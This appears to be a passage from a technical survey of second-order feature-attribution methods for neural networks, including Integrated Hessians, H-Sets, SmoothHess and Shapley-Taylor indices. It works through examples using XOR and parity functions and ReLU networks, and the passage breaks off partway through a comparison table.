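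They compare this with a general requirement for interaction methods. A method that scores groups of up to k features should assign a pure interaction of k or fewer features entirely to its own group. A function is a pure interaction of a group if it depends on every feature in the group and no others, and equals 0 whenever any of them has its baseline value. Integrated Hessians violates this requirement, and so does applying the Shapley value twice, which divides s1·s2 into the same fractions of ¼, ¼ and ½. The violation therefore comes from applying an attribution method twice, not from using gradients.

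The same leak occurs with XOR. From the all-off baseline, turning on either feature alone adds 1, and the interaction at (1, 1) is −2. Integrated Hessians gives a self term of ½ for each feature and a pair total of −1. It understates both the separate effects and the interaction because it moves half of the −2 into the self terms, −½ to each.

The division can even hide an interaction completely. An example is 8·x1·x2 − 9·x1²·x2 at (1, 1), again with a zero baseline. The function is −1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise, so it is a pure interaction. By the rule for monomials, each mixed term is 8·¼ − 9·2/9 = 0, and the self terms are −2 and +1. Read literally, this table would mean that the two features act independently. A zero mixed term therefore doesn't prove additivity, although this function is contrived and the two contributions would rarely cancel exactly in a trained network.

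Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fix the method by first computing each feature's separate effect and each pair's interaction directly, from the outputs with one or two features at their input values and the rest at the baseline. They subtract these from the function and apply Integrated Hessians only to the remainder, which contains interactions of three or more features. For XOR, this gives 1 for each feature and −2 for the pair. For the contrived function, it gives 0 for each feature and −1 for the pair.

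The direct calculation for a pair is the second difference with all other features held at baseline. A function of only two features leaves no remainder, so the repaired method needs four runs and no derivatives. Saturation and the function's values between the corners then don't affect the result. In exactly the cases Integrated Hessians was supposed to explain, the repair replaces it with changes to the inputs. With many features, the repair also requires running the network on every pair.

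Another drawback of the repair is that the rows no longer always add up to the Integrated Gradients scores. For x1²·x2 at (1, 1), those scores are ⅔ and ⅓. If both self terms are 0 and the two mixed terms are equal, both rows have the same sum, so no symmetric table with zero self terms can match both scores. Janizek and colleagues consider it subjective whether to keep interactions out of the self terms or to keep the link to first-order scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also doubt that one method can be best for every purpose.

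The leak is mostly harmless for finding relevant features, because both features in s1·s2 get nonzero self terms and an unused feature gets 0 throughout. It can mislead someone who uses the self terms to decide whether a feature acts on its own. The second difference is more reliable for that purpose.

### Experiments with known interactions

Janizek and colleagues tested how well different methods rank interactions when the right answer is known. They generated ten independent, normally distributed features and drew 20 of the 45 possible pairs. The target was a weighted sum of one term per pair, with random weights that added to 1. They repeated the test for each of five kinds of term: tanh(x_i + x_j), cos(x_i + x_j), the product, the maximum and the minimum. In the example they describe, a network with three layers of 64 units explained over 99 per cent of the target's variance.

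A common test of attribution methods, Remove and Retrain, deletes the features that a method ranks highest, retrains the network and measures how much worse it gets. This doesn't work well for interactions, because deleting both features of a pair also deletes their separate effects. In x1 + x2 + 0.1·x3·x4, for example, deleting x1 and x2 does the most damage, although the only interaction is between x3 and x4. The researchers therefore multiplied the pair's term in the target by random noise instead of deleting the features. They did this to progressively more of the highest-ranked pairs in each sample, retraining the network five times at each step. The error rises fastest for a method that ranks the largest interaction terms first.

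For all five kinds of term, Integrated Hessians did better than Archipelago's detection step, the input Hessian and two methods based on a network's internal structure. The 2020 preprint is inconsistent about how the method compares with Shapley interactions. In the text, Janizek and colleagues claim that their method outperforms all existing methods, but the figure caption makes an exception for a sampled version of the Shapley Interaction Index, which averages the second difference over many contexts. The 2021 journal version supports the caption: Janizek and colleagues report equivalent performance for their method and two Shapley-based indices, and claim an advantage only in computing time.

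The test checks only the order of the pairs, not the size of their scores, so it would not detect the leak into the self terms. Noise in a term such as tanh(x_i + x_j) also destroys the separate effects of x_i and x_j, so the test rewards finding terms more than isolating interactions. The comparison with the input Hessian may also be somewhat uneven. For a product term, the Hessian entry is the term's weight, which is the same in every sample, while the term's size in a given sample also depends on x_i·x_j. Integrated Hessians multiplies by both displacements, so some of its advantage could come from that multiplication rather than from the path.

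Archipelago had won on the functions that Tsang and colleagues designed, so each method did best in its own developers' test. The results are compatible because one test used smooth functions of continuous features, and the other used mostly logical rules with features that are on or off. XOR and parity are more like the logical rules.

To compare computing times, Janizek and colleagues explained 1,000 inputs with networks of 5, 50 and 500 features, calculating the interactions between all pairs of features. They didn't finish the run for the sampled Shapley index with 500 features, which would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours with only 200 samples. They note that Integrated Hessians is slower than the other methods when there are few features, but its relative speed improves as the number grows. This is because graphics processors can calculate the entries of a Hessian in parallel, not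 because the method needs fewer passes through the network than Archipelago.

Butler and colleagues give a smaller test with a target in which some features act alone and others in groups:

3·x1·x2·x3 + x4 + x5 + x5·x6 + x6·x7·x8

They fitted a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model, to 500 noisy examples. They then computed the second-order scores both with the Hessian formulas and by applying Integrated Gradients twice. The two tables approximately agreed, their row sums matched the first-order scores, and the pairs with nonzero entries were those that share a term. Third-order scores are needed to show whether x1, x2 and x3 act as a trio or as three separate pairs, because a table of pairs can't distinguish the two.

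### Interactions in trained models

Nobody knows the true interactions in real data, so the evidence consists of examples. Janizek and colleagues could check one example, from a model that predicts how leukaemia cells respond to combinations of two drugs. The data contain 12,362 measurements with 1,235 features each. Integrated Gradients ranked the presence of the drug Venetoclax as the most important feature, but that feature's score varied widely between samples. Integrated Hessians traced part of this variation to a negative interaction with a second drug, Artemisinin, and data from outside the training set confirmed this interaction.

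Another example shows that an interaction score may reflect saturation. In the phrase "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", DistilBERT shows negative interactions between "movie" and each adjective, but positive ones between the adjectives. The model's confidence that the phrase is negative is 99.81 per cent with one adjective and 99.84 per cent with four. Each extra adjective has less left to change, so the interactions between adjectives are positive even though the adjectives don't soften each other.

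Like the second difference, these scores depend on which output the developer chose to explain. Computing Γ for the score before the final flattening step would help distinguish features that have a combined meaning from features whose effects are limited by the same ceiling on the output.

### Groups of pixels in H-Sets

The most recent work returns to the Hessian at a point, despite saturation. H-Sets, presented by Mehrotra and colleagues at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, looks for groups of pixels that jointly influence an image classifier. The full Hessian is far too large for this, since an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has about 150,000 inputs, which gives a Hessian with more than 22 billion entries.

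Mehrotra and colleagues avoid the full matrix by growing each group from one pixel:

1. A separate model, Segment Anything, divides the image into regions.
2. The pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score in a region becomes the starting point.
3. The method computes this pixel's row of the Hessian and adds the pixels whose entries exceed a threshold, by default 0.5.
4. It repeats the search from the added pixels until the group reaches a maximum size of 2,000 or 3,000.
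5. It builds five such groups and scores each one with gradients along a path from a black image.

They use the Hessian only to find the groups, not to score them, because they recognise that saturation makes its entries too small. But finding the groups depends on the same entries. For tanh(5·s1·s2) at a corner, the mixed entry is −0.008, which would never pass the threshold.

Another problem is that the rule accepts only positive entries, so it would reject the XOR polynomial's mixed entry, which is −2 everywhere. If a classifier has one score for "different" and the opposite score for "same", H-Sets can find the pair when explaining the "same" score and miss it when explaining the "different" score. Using absolute values would remove this asymmetry. The starting pixel is also a problem in these cases, because H-Sets chooses it with a first-order method that can give a relevant pixel a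 score of zero.

Mehrotra and colleagues repeated the pixel-replacement test from the bird photographs on ImageNet, a standard benchmark. H-Sets scored between 0.26 and 0.38 on four networks and Integrated Gradients between 0.06 and 0.30, where higher is better. H-Sets scored highest on every network among the six methods in the main comparison. The supplement adds DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference image and doesn't look for interactions. DeepLIFT outperformed H-Sets on two of the networks, scoring 0.43 on both, while H-Sets scored 0.34 and 0.38.

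It is also unclear how much the Hessian contributes. Varying the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 hardly changed the results, and groups of 250 pixels did slightly better than groups of 2,000. Choosing the starting pixels at random instead of with Integrated Gradients lowered the score on all eight combinations of network and data set, for example from 0.65 to 0.50 for one network on bird photographs, so part of the success comes from a first-order score. A more direct test would keep the same regions and starting pixels but fill the groups without the Hessian.

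The main comparison includes two methods that differ only in whether they use the Hessian. Both look for the small change to an image that most increases the classifier's error, one with the gradient alone and the other with the Hessian as well. Mehrotra and colleagues report the same average faithfulness for both, to two decimal places, on all eight combinations. This suggests that tests based on removing pixels are a poor way to detect the benefit of second derivatives, because most important pixels probably have a first-order score as well. The result doesn't show that the networks lack interactions.

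According to the supplement, H-Sets takes 16 to 46 seconds per image, Archipelago takes 6 to 14, and Integrated Gradients takes less than 0.3.

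## Getting second derivatives out of ReLU networks

The Hessian at a point and Integrated Hessians both need a network whose slope changes gradually, and many image classifiers lack this property. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues note in *SmoothHess* (2023) that the widely used ResNet and VGG families use only ReLU activations. A ReLU's graph is two straight lines that meet in a kink at zero.

A network of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and is linear inside each one. *Measuring Complexity of Learning Schemes Using Hessian-Schatten Total Variation* (2021) expresses the gradient of such a function as one fixed slope vector per region. Every second derivative is therefore 0 inside a region. The gradient can jump at the boundaries, and where it does, the second derivatives don't exist. Because the boundaries take up no volume, the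 Hessian is zero almost everywhere.

The zero Hessian of a ReLU network gives no information about interactions. ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) is additive, while ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) computes AND on inputs of 0 and 1, yet both have a zero Hessian away from their kinks. Networks with other components can have nonzero second derivatives. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts the piecewise linear ResNet101 with MobileNetV4, which combines ReLU stages with smooth attention blocks.

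### Two ReLU networks for XOR

Two small networks can be used to compare the available remedies:

A = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

B = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

A and B both match XOR at all four corners. All values given for them below follow from the formulas, not from the literature. The gradients use the common software convention that a ReLU has slope 0 at its kink.

| Input | Output of both | Gradient of A | Gradient of B |
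|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |

At (1, 1), gradient × input is therefore zero for both features in A and nonzero for both in B. The zero in A doesn't depend on the slope c chosen at the kink, because the two ReLUs contribute c and −c, which cancel. For B at (1, 0), however, each derivative is 1 − 2c, which can be anything from 1 to −1.

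*Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021) shows that this choice can matter in real networks. In 32-bit arithmetic, it changed the computed gradients considerably about half of the time. Software also needs a convention for the second derivative, usually 0. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) stresses that the matrix computed at a kink results from these conventions and is not necessarily a true Hessian.

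### Replacing ReLU with softplus

Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network with softplus, a smooth approximation, and leave the weights unchanged:

s(z) = (1/β)·ln(1 + e^(βz))

Here β is the sharpness, not the path variable in the Integrated Hessians formula. (Their preprint has e^(−βz), which approximates ReLU(−z).) The second derivative of softplus is a spike around z = 0 with height β/4 and area 1, so it gets taller and narrower as β grows. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) describes the same behavior for GELU, another smooth activation function.

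For A, the mixed derivative is −2 times the spike's height at x1 − x2. The straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the kink, where x1 = x2, so the mixed derivative is −β/2 along the whole path. Integrated Hessians multiplies this by an average path weight of ¼, which gives a mixed term of −β/8.

The path crosses the kinks of B instead of running along them. The first kink is at the baseline, where the path weight −u·ln(u) is 0, and the second is halfway along, where the weight is (ln 2)/2. Because x1 + x2 changes twice as fast as u, a spike of area 1 contributes half its area. The factor −2 in front of the second ReLU cancels this halving and makes the contribution negative, so the mixed term tends to −(ln 2)/2, about −0.35, as β grows. For the XOR polynomial, which needs no smoothing, the mixed term is −½.

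The table compares these terms with the second difference over the four corners of the smoothed network.

| β | A: mixed term | A: second difference | B: mixed term | B: second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.48 | −0.07 | −0.29 |
| 10 | −1.25 | −1.72 | −0.30 | −1.65 |
| 100 | −12.5 | −1.97 | −0.34 | −1.97 |
| limit | −∞ | −2 | −0.35 | −2 |

The mixed term is negative throughout, as it should be. But at β = 100, it is about 37 times as large for A as for B, although the two networks have the same truth table. Janizek and colleagues cite a proof that switching to softplus barely changes a network's outputs and first-order scores. The table shows that this stability doesn't extend to second-order scores.

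When the softplus is very sharp, a small change in the input from (1, 1) to (1, 0.9) also reduces the interaction for A from very large to almost zero. At (1, 0.9), the path starts on the kink but then moves away from it. The mixed term there is −1.06 for β = 10, −2.06 for β = 100 and −0.49 for β = 1,000, and it tends to 0 as β increases further.

The scale of the weights matters too. Since ReLU(10z)/10 = ReLU(z), we can multiply the weights into both ReLUs of A by 10 and divide the weights out of them by 10 without changing the function. But when we replace ReLU with softplus at the same β, the rescaled network's mixed term at (1, 1) is ten times as large. Integrated Hessians gives equal scores to networks that compute the same function, but smoothing makes these two compute different functions.

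The average mixed derivative over the whole square is more stable than its value at a point or along a path. This average equals the second difference, which approaches −2 for both networks. It is hard to estimate from random points when β is very large. At β = 1,000, about 99 per cent of the spike's area in A lies where x1 and x2 differ by less than 0.005. Only about 1 per cent of random points fall in this strip, so a sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of missing it.

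Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, use an average of this kind. They switch to softplus only for the analysis, compute the Hessian at a sample of data points and average the absolute values of its entries. They tested this on artificial loan data in which two features interact by design. For a network with an R² of 0.99, the only strong interaction in the heat map was between these two features. This supports using softplus to find interacting pairs, but the test doesn't check the size of the scores.

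Mehrotra and colleagues found that interactions computed with softplus were noisy in their image classifiers and chose a different smoothing function for H-Sets. The formula they print approximates the derivative of ReLU, not ReLU itself. It equals 1 + z/√(z² + τ) for negative z and z/√(z² + τ) otherwise, so it drops from 1 to 0 at z = 0. If software differentiates each piece separately, it misses this drop and produces a spike with area 2 instead of 1. The spike's height is 1/√τ, or about 32 for the value τ = 0.001 in their plots. Their threshold of 0.5 for a Hessian entry therefore has no fixed meaning unless τ is specified.

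### SmoothHess

Torop and colleagues smooth the output of the whole network instead of each ReLU. They add random Gaussian noise δ to the input, with standard deviation σ for every feature in the simplest version, and average the output:

h(x) = E[f(x + δ)]

SmoothHess is the Hessian of h. We can't get it by averaging the Hessians of f at the noisy inputs, because these are all zero. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) explains why the two differ for a single ReLU with a random input. Each sample has a second derivative of 0 almost everywhere, but the second derivative of the average equals the probability density of the input at the kink. A small shift moves some samples across the kink, which changes the average slope.

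Stein's lemma, a result about the normal distribution, makes it possible to calculate this Hessian from gradients alone. The derivation has three steps:

1. The gradient of h is the average gradient of f at the noisy inputs. As an integral over all points z, it is ∫ ∇f(z)·q(z − x) dz, where q is the Gaussian density.
2. In this integral, x appears only in q. We can therefore differentiate again without differentiating ∇f.
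3. The derivative of q(z − x) with respect to x_i is q(z − x)·(z_i − x_i)/σ², and z_i − x_i is the noise δ_i.

The result is

∂²h/∂x_i∂x_j = (1/σ²) · E[δ_i · ∂f/∂x_j(x + δ)]

This entry is the slope of the line that best predicts the derivative for feature j from the noise in feature i, so it is positive if the derivative tends to rise with the noise. Torop and colleagues prove a more general version that allows different amounts of noise in different directions and covers ReLU networks.

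For A at (1, 1), the derivative with respect to x2 is −1 if δ1 is larger than δ2 and +1 if δ1 is smaller. The larger of two independent noise values is σ/√π on average, and the smaller is −σ/√π. The product of δ1 and the derivative therefore averages −σ/√π in both cases. Dividing by σ² gives a mixed entry of −1/(σ√π).

| σ | A at (1, 1) | B at (1, 1) | XOR polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −5.64 | 0.00 | −2 |
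| 0.25 | −2.26 | −0.04 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −1.13 | −0.40 | −2 |
| 1 | −0.56 | −0.34 | −2 |

SmoothHess recovers the correct sign for A at every σ, but for B it needs enough noise to reach the nearest kink, about 0.71 from (1, 1). A is a symmetric code along the direction (1, −1), since its output depends only on the size of x1 − x2. The diagonal entries of its estimated Hessian are +1/(σ√π), so this direction is the top eigenvector at every σ.

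Unlike softplus, this method gives the same result for any two networks that compute the same function, because it uses only the function's values and gradients. For example, rescaling the weights inside A doesn't change the result if the network still computes the same function.

Torop and colleagues bound the error of an estimate from random samples. The required number of samples grows in proportion to the number of features and to 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error, measured as the most the error matrix can stretch a unit vector. The bound contains constants that depend on the network and the noise, so a user can't read the number of samples directly from it. For A at (1, 1), about 57 gradient calls give a standard error of 10 per cent for any σ, if we average the entries for (1, 2) and (2, 1) as the method does.

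Too few samples can create false interactions. For B at (1, 1) with σ = 0.1, the correct entry is practically zero, but an estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of about 0.7. This error arises because the estimator multiplies the constant gradient (−1, −1) by noise whose sample average isn't exactly zero. Subtracting the gradient at x from every sampled gradient before multiplying by the noise removes this error without changing the expected result. For B, the estimate is then exactly zero unless a sample crosses a kink.

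### Experiments with SmoothHess

Torop and colleagues first trained a network on an artificial function of two features, K·x1·x2, where K is 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. At the origin, where the quadrants meet, the average interaction is 2.5. SmoothHess gave about 2.5 for all but the smallest amounts of noise. The softplus Hessian was near 2.5 only for a narrow range of β. They attribute this to softplus smoothing each neuron separately, which makes the overall smoothing uneven.

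An average of 2.5 hides the strong negative interaction in one quadrant, although it is a natural target for a symmetric method. If K were 5, 3, 2 and −10 in the four quadrants, SmoothHess would be 0 at the origin for every σ, even though the features interact in all of them. Averaging can therefore cancel interactions in smoothed second derivatives too.

Torop and colleagues next tested how well gradients and Hessians predict a network's output near an input. They used classifiers for images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FMNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10), and measured the mean squared error within each of three distances from the input. SmoothHess, combined with the smoothed gradient, had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of data set, output and distance.

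For the digit classifier's class score at the largest distance, the error was 0.00039 with the smoothed gradient alone, 0.000081 with softplus derivatives up to second order and 0.000067 with SmoothHess. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding errors were 0.49, 0.25 and 0.12. The SmoothHess results came from trying only three values of σ, while the softplus results used the best of more than 100 values of β.

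These results are good evidence that second-order terms contain useful information about ReLU networks, even though the ordinary Hessian is zero. They don't show how much of the improvement comes from interactions, because the diagonal entries also help predict the output. A test with only the mixed entries would separate the effect of interactions from that of the diagonal entries.

The benefit was smaller when Torop and colleagues used the derivatives to find image changes that cause a wrong classification. For changes of size 0.3 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 26.5 per cent with SmoothHess and to 27.5 per cent with the smoothed gradient alone. For changes of size 1, the gradient alone did better, lowering accuracy to 0, compared with 4.5 per cent for SmoothHess. They suggest that the network may be too complex over such a large area for the second-order term to help.

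The main computational problem is the size of the Hessian. With d features, multiplying the noise by the gradient fills a d-by-d table for every sample, so time and memory grow with d². Torop and colleagues suggest estimating only the top eigenvectors, which would suit the search for a symmetric code. Someone checking one feature with a zero score can also compute a single row of the table, which takes time and memory proportional to d.

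### Learning the derivatives with a second network

Shahid, Rahulamathavan and Dogan (2024), in *Second Glance*, compute the original network's first derivatives over the data, train a second network to predict these derivatives from the inputs, and differentiate the second network. This estimates the original network's Hessian without smoothing the original network.

The tests used data on bank marketing and adult incomes, with five features each. The second network's predictions of the derivatives had an R² of 0.914 for the bank data and 0.826 for the income data. However, a good fit to the derivatives doesn't guarantee a good estimate of how they change. In A, the derivative with respect to x1 is a step from −1 to +1. The second network can fit this step well and still have almost any slope at the jump. So the estimate depends on smoothing here too, but training determines how much smoothing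 there is, and the user can't set it directly.

The validation is also unconvincing. Shahid and colleagues compared the signs of their interactions with those of Shapley interactions from a separate model built with XGBoost, a decision-tree library. The signs agreed 45.4 per cent of the time for the bank data and 50.4 per cent for the income data. If both signs are equally likely, random guesses also agree half the time on average, so these figures are not evidence that the method works, although Shahid and colleagues argue that a match of about 50 per cent would be extremely unlikely by chance. The figures don't show that the method fails either, because the two models may have learned different interactions.

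### An earlier approach using the loss

Before these methods, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, obtained a nonzero Hessian from a ReLU classifier without smoothing it. They differentiated the loss, the measure of error used in training, instead of a class score. The class scores are linear near the input, but the softmax that turns them into probabilities is curved. The Hessian of the loss is

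H = W · (diag(p) − p·pᵀ) · Wᵀ

where the columns of W are the gradients of the class scores, p contains the class probabilities and diag(p) is the matrix with these probabilities on its diagonal.

Singla and colleagues prove that when there are many classes and the predicted class has a probability close to 1, the Hessian H has essentially one important direction, parallel to the gradient of the loss, so adding the Hessian hardly changes the explanation. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the explanations with and without the Hessian were similar when the classifier was confident and differed substantially when it wasn't. The researchers conjecture that the second-order explanation is more faithful in uncertain cases, but they judge the explanations by appearance.

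For two classes, the formula gives the same result at any level of confidence. H equals p1·p2·g·gᵀ, where g is the difference between the two score gradients. The gradient of the loss is also a multiple of g, so the Hessian adds no new direction.

This approach can't correct a false zero from a ReLU network. If a feature's derivative is zero for every class score, its row in W is zero, and so is its row in H. For example, with class scores A and 0, H is zero at (1, 1). The formula can also produce a nonzero mixed entry for features that don't interact in the class scores. For class scores x1 + x2 and 0, the mixed entry at (0, 0) is ¼, which comes entirely from the softmax.

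Singla and colleagues' two methods received identical average faithfulness scores in the H-Sets experiments, which used correctly classified images from data sets with many classes. If the classifiers were also confident, the theorem explains the tie, and the tie is not evidence against Hessians of class scores.

### Choosing the smoothing and recognising artefacts

A ReLU network has no true Hessian for the smoothed one to approach. As σ shrinks, each SmoothHess entry at a fixed input either tends to 0, as in B at (1, 1), or grows in proportion to 1/σ, as in A. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* gives a general upper bound on the curvature of a smoothed network that also grows in proportion to 1/σ, even though the smoothed outputs converge to the original ones. Choosing σ therefore means choosing the distance over which to look for an interaction.

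Torop and colleagues recommend σ = r/√d to examine changes of total size r in d features, because with many features the noise vector almost always has a length close to σ·√d. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels and r = 1, this gives σ = 1/28, or about 0.036. To check two yes-or-no features, we can add noise to those two alone. A σ of about half the distance between off and on is a reasonable starting point, since both A and B show the negative interaction at σ = 0.5.

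There is no similar rule for β, because the same β smooths neurons with small weights over a larger distance in input space. Comparing outputs before and after the switch to softplus gives a practical lower limit. At β = 1, the second difference in A shrinks from −2 to −0.48, so most of the XOR is gone. Computing time sets the upper limit. Janizek and colleagues prove that, for a one-layer network, the number of path points needed is at most proportional to β², so a tenfold increase in β can require 100 times as many points.

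Repeating the calculation with several values of β or σ spanning at least a factor of ten helps to identify artefacts. If an entry doubles whenever β doubles or σ halves, a kink runs through the input or along the path, and the entry's size mainly reflects the smoothing. For SmoothHess, multiplying such an entry by σ gives a stable measure of the change in slope at the kink. This product is −0.56 for the mixed entry of A.

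If an entry disappears with less smoothing, the kink may be elsewhere in the range of the data, as in B, or outside it. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) is additive when both features are between 0 and 1. But its kink lies at x1 + x2 = −1, and the smoothed mixed entry at (0, 0) is 0.20 for softplus with β = 1 and 0.22 for SmoothHess with σ = 1. The second difference of the original network distinguishes the two cases, because it is −2 for B and 0 for this function.

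## Recovering parity of three or more features

Each second derivative, exact or smoothed, is taken with respect to one or two features. For the parity of three features, s1·s2·s3 in ±1 coding, all the second derivatives can be zero, just as the gradient can be zero for XOR. Uncited calculations follow directly from the formulas.

### Derivatives of order k

The derivative of s1·s2·s3 with respect to s1 is s2·s3. Differentiating again with respect to s2 leaves s3, and then with respect to s3 leaves 1. At the centre, where all three features are 0, the gradient and the Hessian are therefore zero, and the lowest-order nonzero derivative is the third. For a parity of k features, the lowest-order nonzero derivative is the k-th.

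The Hessian is more informative at a corner, where every feature is +1 or −1. The mixed entry for any two features of a k-feature parity is the product of the other k − 2 features, so it is also +1 or −1. Any entry involving a feature outside the parity is 0. A single Hessian at a corner therefore shows which features interact, but not whether they interact as one group or as several pairs.

| | s1·s2·s3 | s1·s2 + s1·s3 + s2·s3 |
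|---|---|---|
| Mixed entry for s1 and s2 | s3 | 1 |
| The same entry at (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| The same entry at (1, 1, −1) | −1 | 1 |
| Mean over all corners | 0 | 1 |
| Mean square over all corners | 1 | 1 |
| Third derivative | 1 | 0 |

At (1, 1, 1), the three-way parity x₁x₂x₃ and the sum of pairs x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ have the same Hessian, with 0 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. Their Hessians differ at (1, 1, −1). Averaging the Hessians over balanced inputs cancels the parity's entries but leaves those of the sum of pairs. The mean squares of the off-diagonal entries are nonzero for both functions. If an entry's mean square exceeds the square of its mean, the interaction of that pair depends on at least one other feature.

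We can find which remaining features a Hessian entry depends on by multiplying the entry by each feature's value and averaging over inputs. For s1·s2·s3, the entry for s1 and s2 is s3, so the average is 1 for s3 and 0 for an unused feature, and no third derivatives are needed. This fails with four features, because the entry for s1 and s2 is then s3·s4, an XOR that correlates with neither s3 nor s4 alone. Each differentiation removes only one feature from the parity, so the same problem remains until one feature is left.

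These values hold for the polynomial, but a network that computes parity as a cosine of the number of active features has a third derivative of 0 at every corner. Replacing each ReLU in a ReLU network with softplus gives nonzero third derivatives whose peak grows with the square of the sharpness β, from about 10 at β = 10 to about 960 at β = 100. Their size therefore depends even more on the smoothing than the Hessian's does.

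Third differences avoid both problems. They extend the second difference to the eight on/off combinations of three features, adding the outputs where one or three features are on and subtracting the outputs where none or two are on. For parity with outputs 0 and 1, the result is 1 + 3 − 0 − 0 = 4, however the network computes it. A group of k features needs 2^k runs of the network.

### Adding Taylor terms can increase the error

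Adding an order to the expansion of a parity can make the approximation much worse. In 0/1 coding, when a parity of k features is expanded around the all-off input, the order-j term is (−2)^(j−1) times the sum of all products of j features. When all k features are on, that term equals (−2)^(j−1)·C(k, j), where C(k, j) is the number of groups of size j. The table shows the sums of these terms.

| Highest order included | 3 features | 4 features | 10 features |
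|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | −3 | −8 | −80 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 400 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −1,280 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | −3,968 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True output | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For three features, the first-order estimate is wrong by 2 and the second-order estimate by 4. For ten features, the error peaks at order six and disappears only at order ten. These errors are large because the far corner, where every feature is 1, is a long way from the expansion point at all zeros. With three features at 0.1 each, the polynomial is 0.244, and the first- and second-order estimates are 0.3 and 0.24. In ±1 coding, an expansion around the centre for k features gives 0 at every order below k and the exact output at order k.

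This matters for methods that attribute the expansion instead of the network. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) expands the network around the input, evaluates the expansion at the baseline and distributes its terms among the features. A term that contains a single feature goes to that feature. A term that contains several features may be divided only among them, but the rule doesn't set their shares. The paper requires an attribution to have a small approximation error, assign terms correctly and use an unbiased baseline. It reports that methods meeting more of these requirements tended to perform better on MNIST and ImageNet.

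Deng and colleagues expect a second-order expansion to be more faithful than a first-order one because its error is smaller. Parity is a counterexample. Expanding from the input to the baseline gives errors the same size as those in the table.

Even an exact expansion with a correct assignment can produce a false zero. Suppose each joint term is divided equally among its features, as in Integrated Gradients. In the parity of four features with all of them on, a feature gets 1 from its own term, −3 from its three pairs, +4 from its three triples and −2 from the group of four, which sum to 0. For three features, the contributions are 1, −2 and 4/3, which sum to ⅓. The separate terms show that the feature matters, but adding them into one score loses that information, so recovering a parity requires reporting groups separately.

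### Composing path attributions

Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients twice. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler et al., October 2025) extends this to any order. It treats Integrated Gradients for feature i as an operator A_i that turns one function of the input into another. The third-order score of features i, j and k is then A_i A_j A_k f. The operators are linear and commute. Summing the third-order scores over k gives the second-order scores, so completeness holds at every order.

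For s1·s2·s3 at (1, 1, 1) with the centre as baseline, each operator multiplies the function by ⅓. All nine second-order scores are therefore 1/9. The function

(4/9)·(s1·s2 + s1·s3 + s2·s3) − (1/9)·(s1 + s2 + s3)

gets exactly the same nine scores and the same output at both points, although it has no three-way interaction. Third-order scores separate the two. The score for features 1, 2 and 3 is 1/27 for the parity and 0 for the other function, because no term of the latter survives all three operators.

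As the order increases, a larger share of an interaction is assigned to self terms, the scores in which a feature repeats. The three-way parity has 27 third-order scores of 1/27 each, but only six of them involve three different features, so these make up 2/9 of the total. In general, the share assigned to the correct group of k features is k!/k^k, which is 50 per cent for two features, 22 per cent for three and 4 per cent for five. A nonzero score for k different features is good evidence of a joint effect, but its size greatly understates the effect.

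Butler and colleagues computed third-order scores for their artificial function, which contains two products of three features each, and found the groups they expected. They fitted a smooth model to data in which both products were always positive, so the test didn't involve the cancellations that make parity difficult.

### Indices with a limit on group size

The Shapley-Taylor index, which Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal introduced in 2020, uses outputs at corners instead of derivatives. Its starting point is the coefficient m(T) of each group T, the part of the group's joint effect that no smaller group accounts for:

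m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |L|) · f(L)

The sum runs over all groups L inside T, and f(L) is the output when only the features in L have their input values. For the parity of three features that are all on in the input and all off in the baseline, m is 1 for each feature, −2 for each pair and 4 for the triple.

The user chooses a maximum group size ℓ. A group T smaller than ℓ gets its own coefficient m(T). A group of size ℓ gets its own coefficient plus an equal share of the coefficient of every larger group that contains it, as in a Taylor expansion whose last term absorbs the remainder. At ℓ = 2, each feature gets 1, and each pair gets −2 + 4/3 = −⅔, where 4/3 is its share of the triple's coefficient. The total is 3·1 − 3·⅔ = 1, the correct change in output. At ℓ = 1, the index is the ordinary Shapley value, and at ℓ = 3, it returns the coefficients 1, −2 and 4.

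Other indices treat the remainder differently. The appendix to *ProxySPEX* lists formulas for several of them, and the table applies these formulas to two parities with all features on.

| Index | Three features: single | Three features: pair | Four features: single | Four features: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | ⅓ | – | 0 | – |
| Shapley-Taylor, ℓ = 2 | 1 | −⅔ | 1 | −⅔ |
| Shapley interaction index | ⅓ | 0 | 0 | −⅔ |
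| Faith-Banzhaf, ℓ = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

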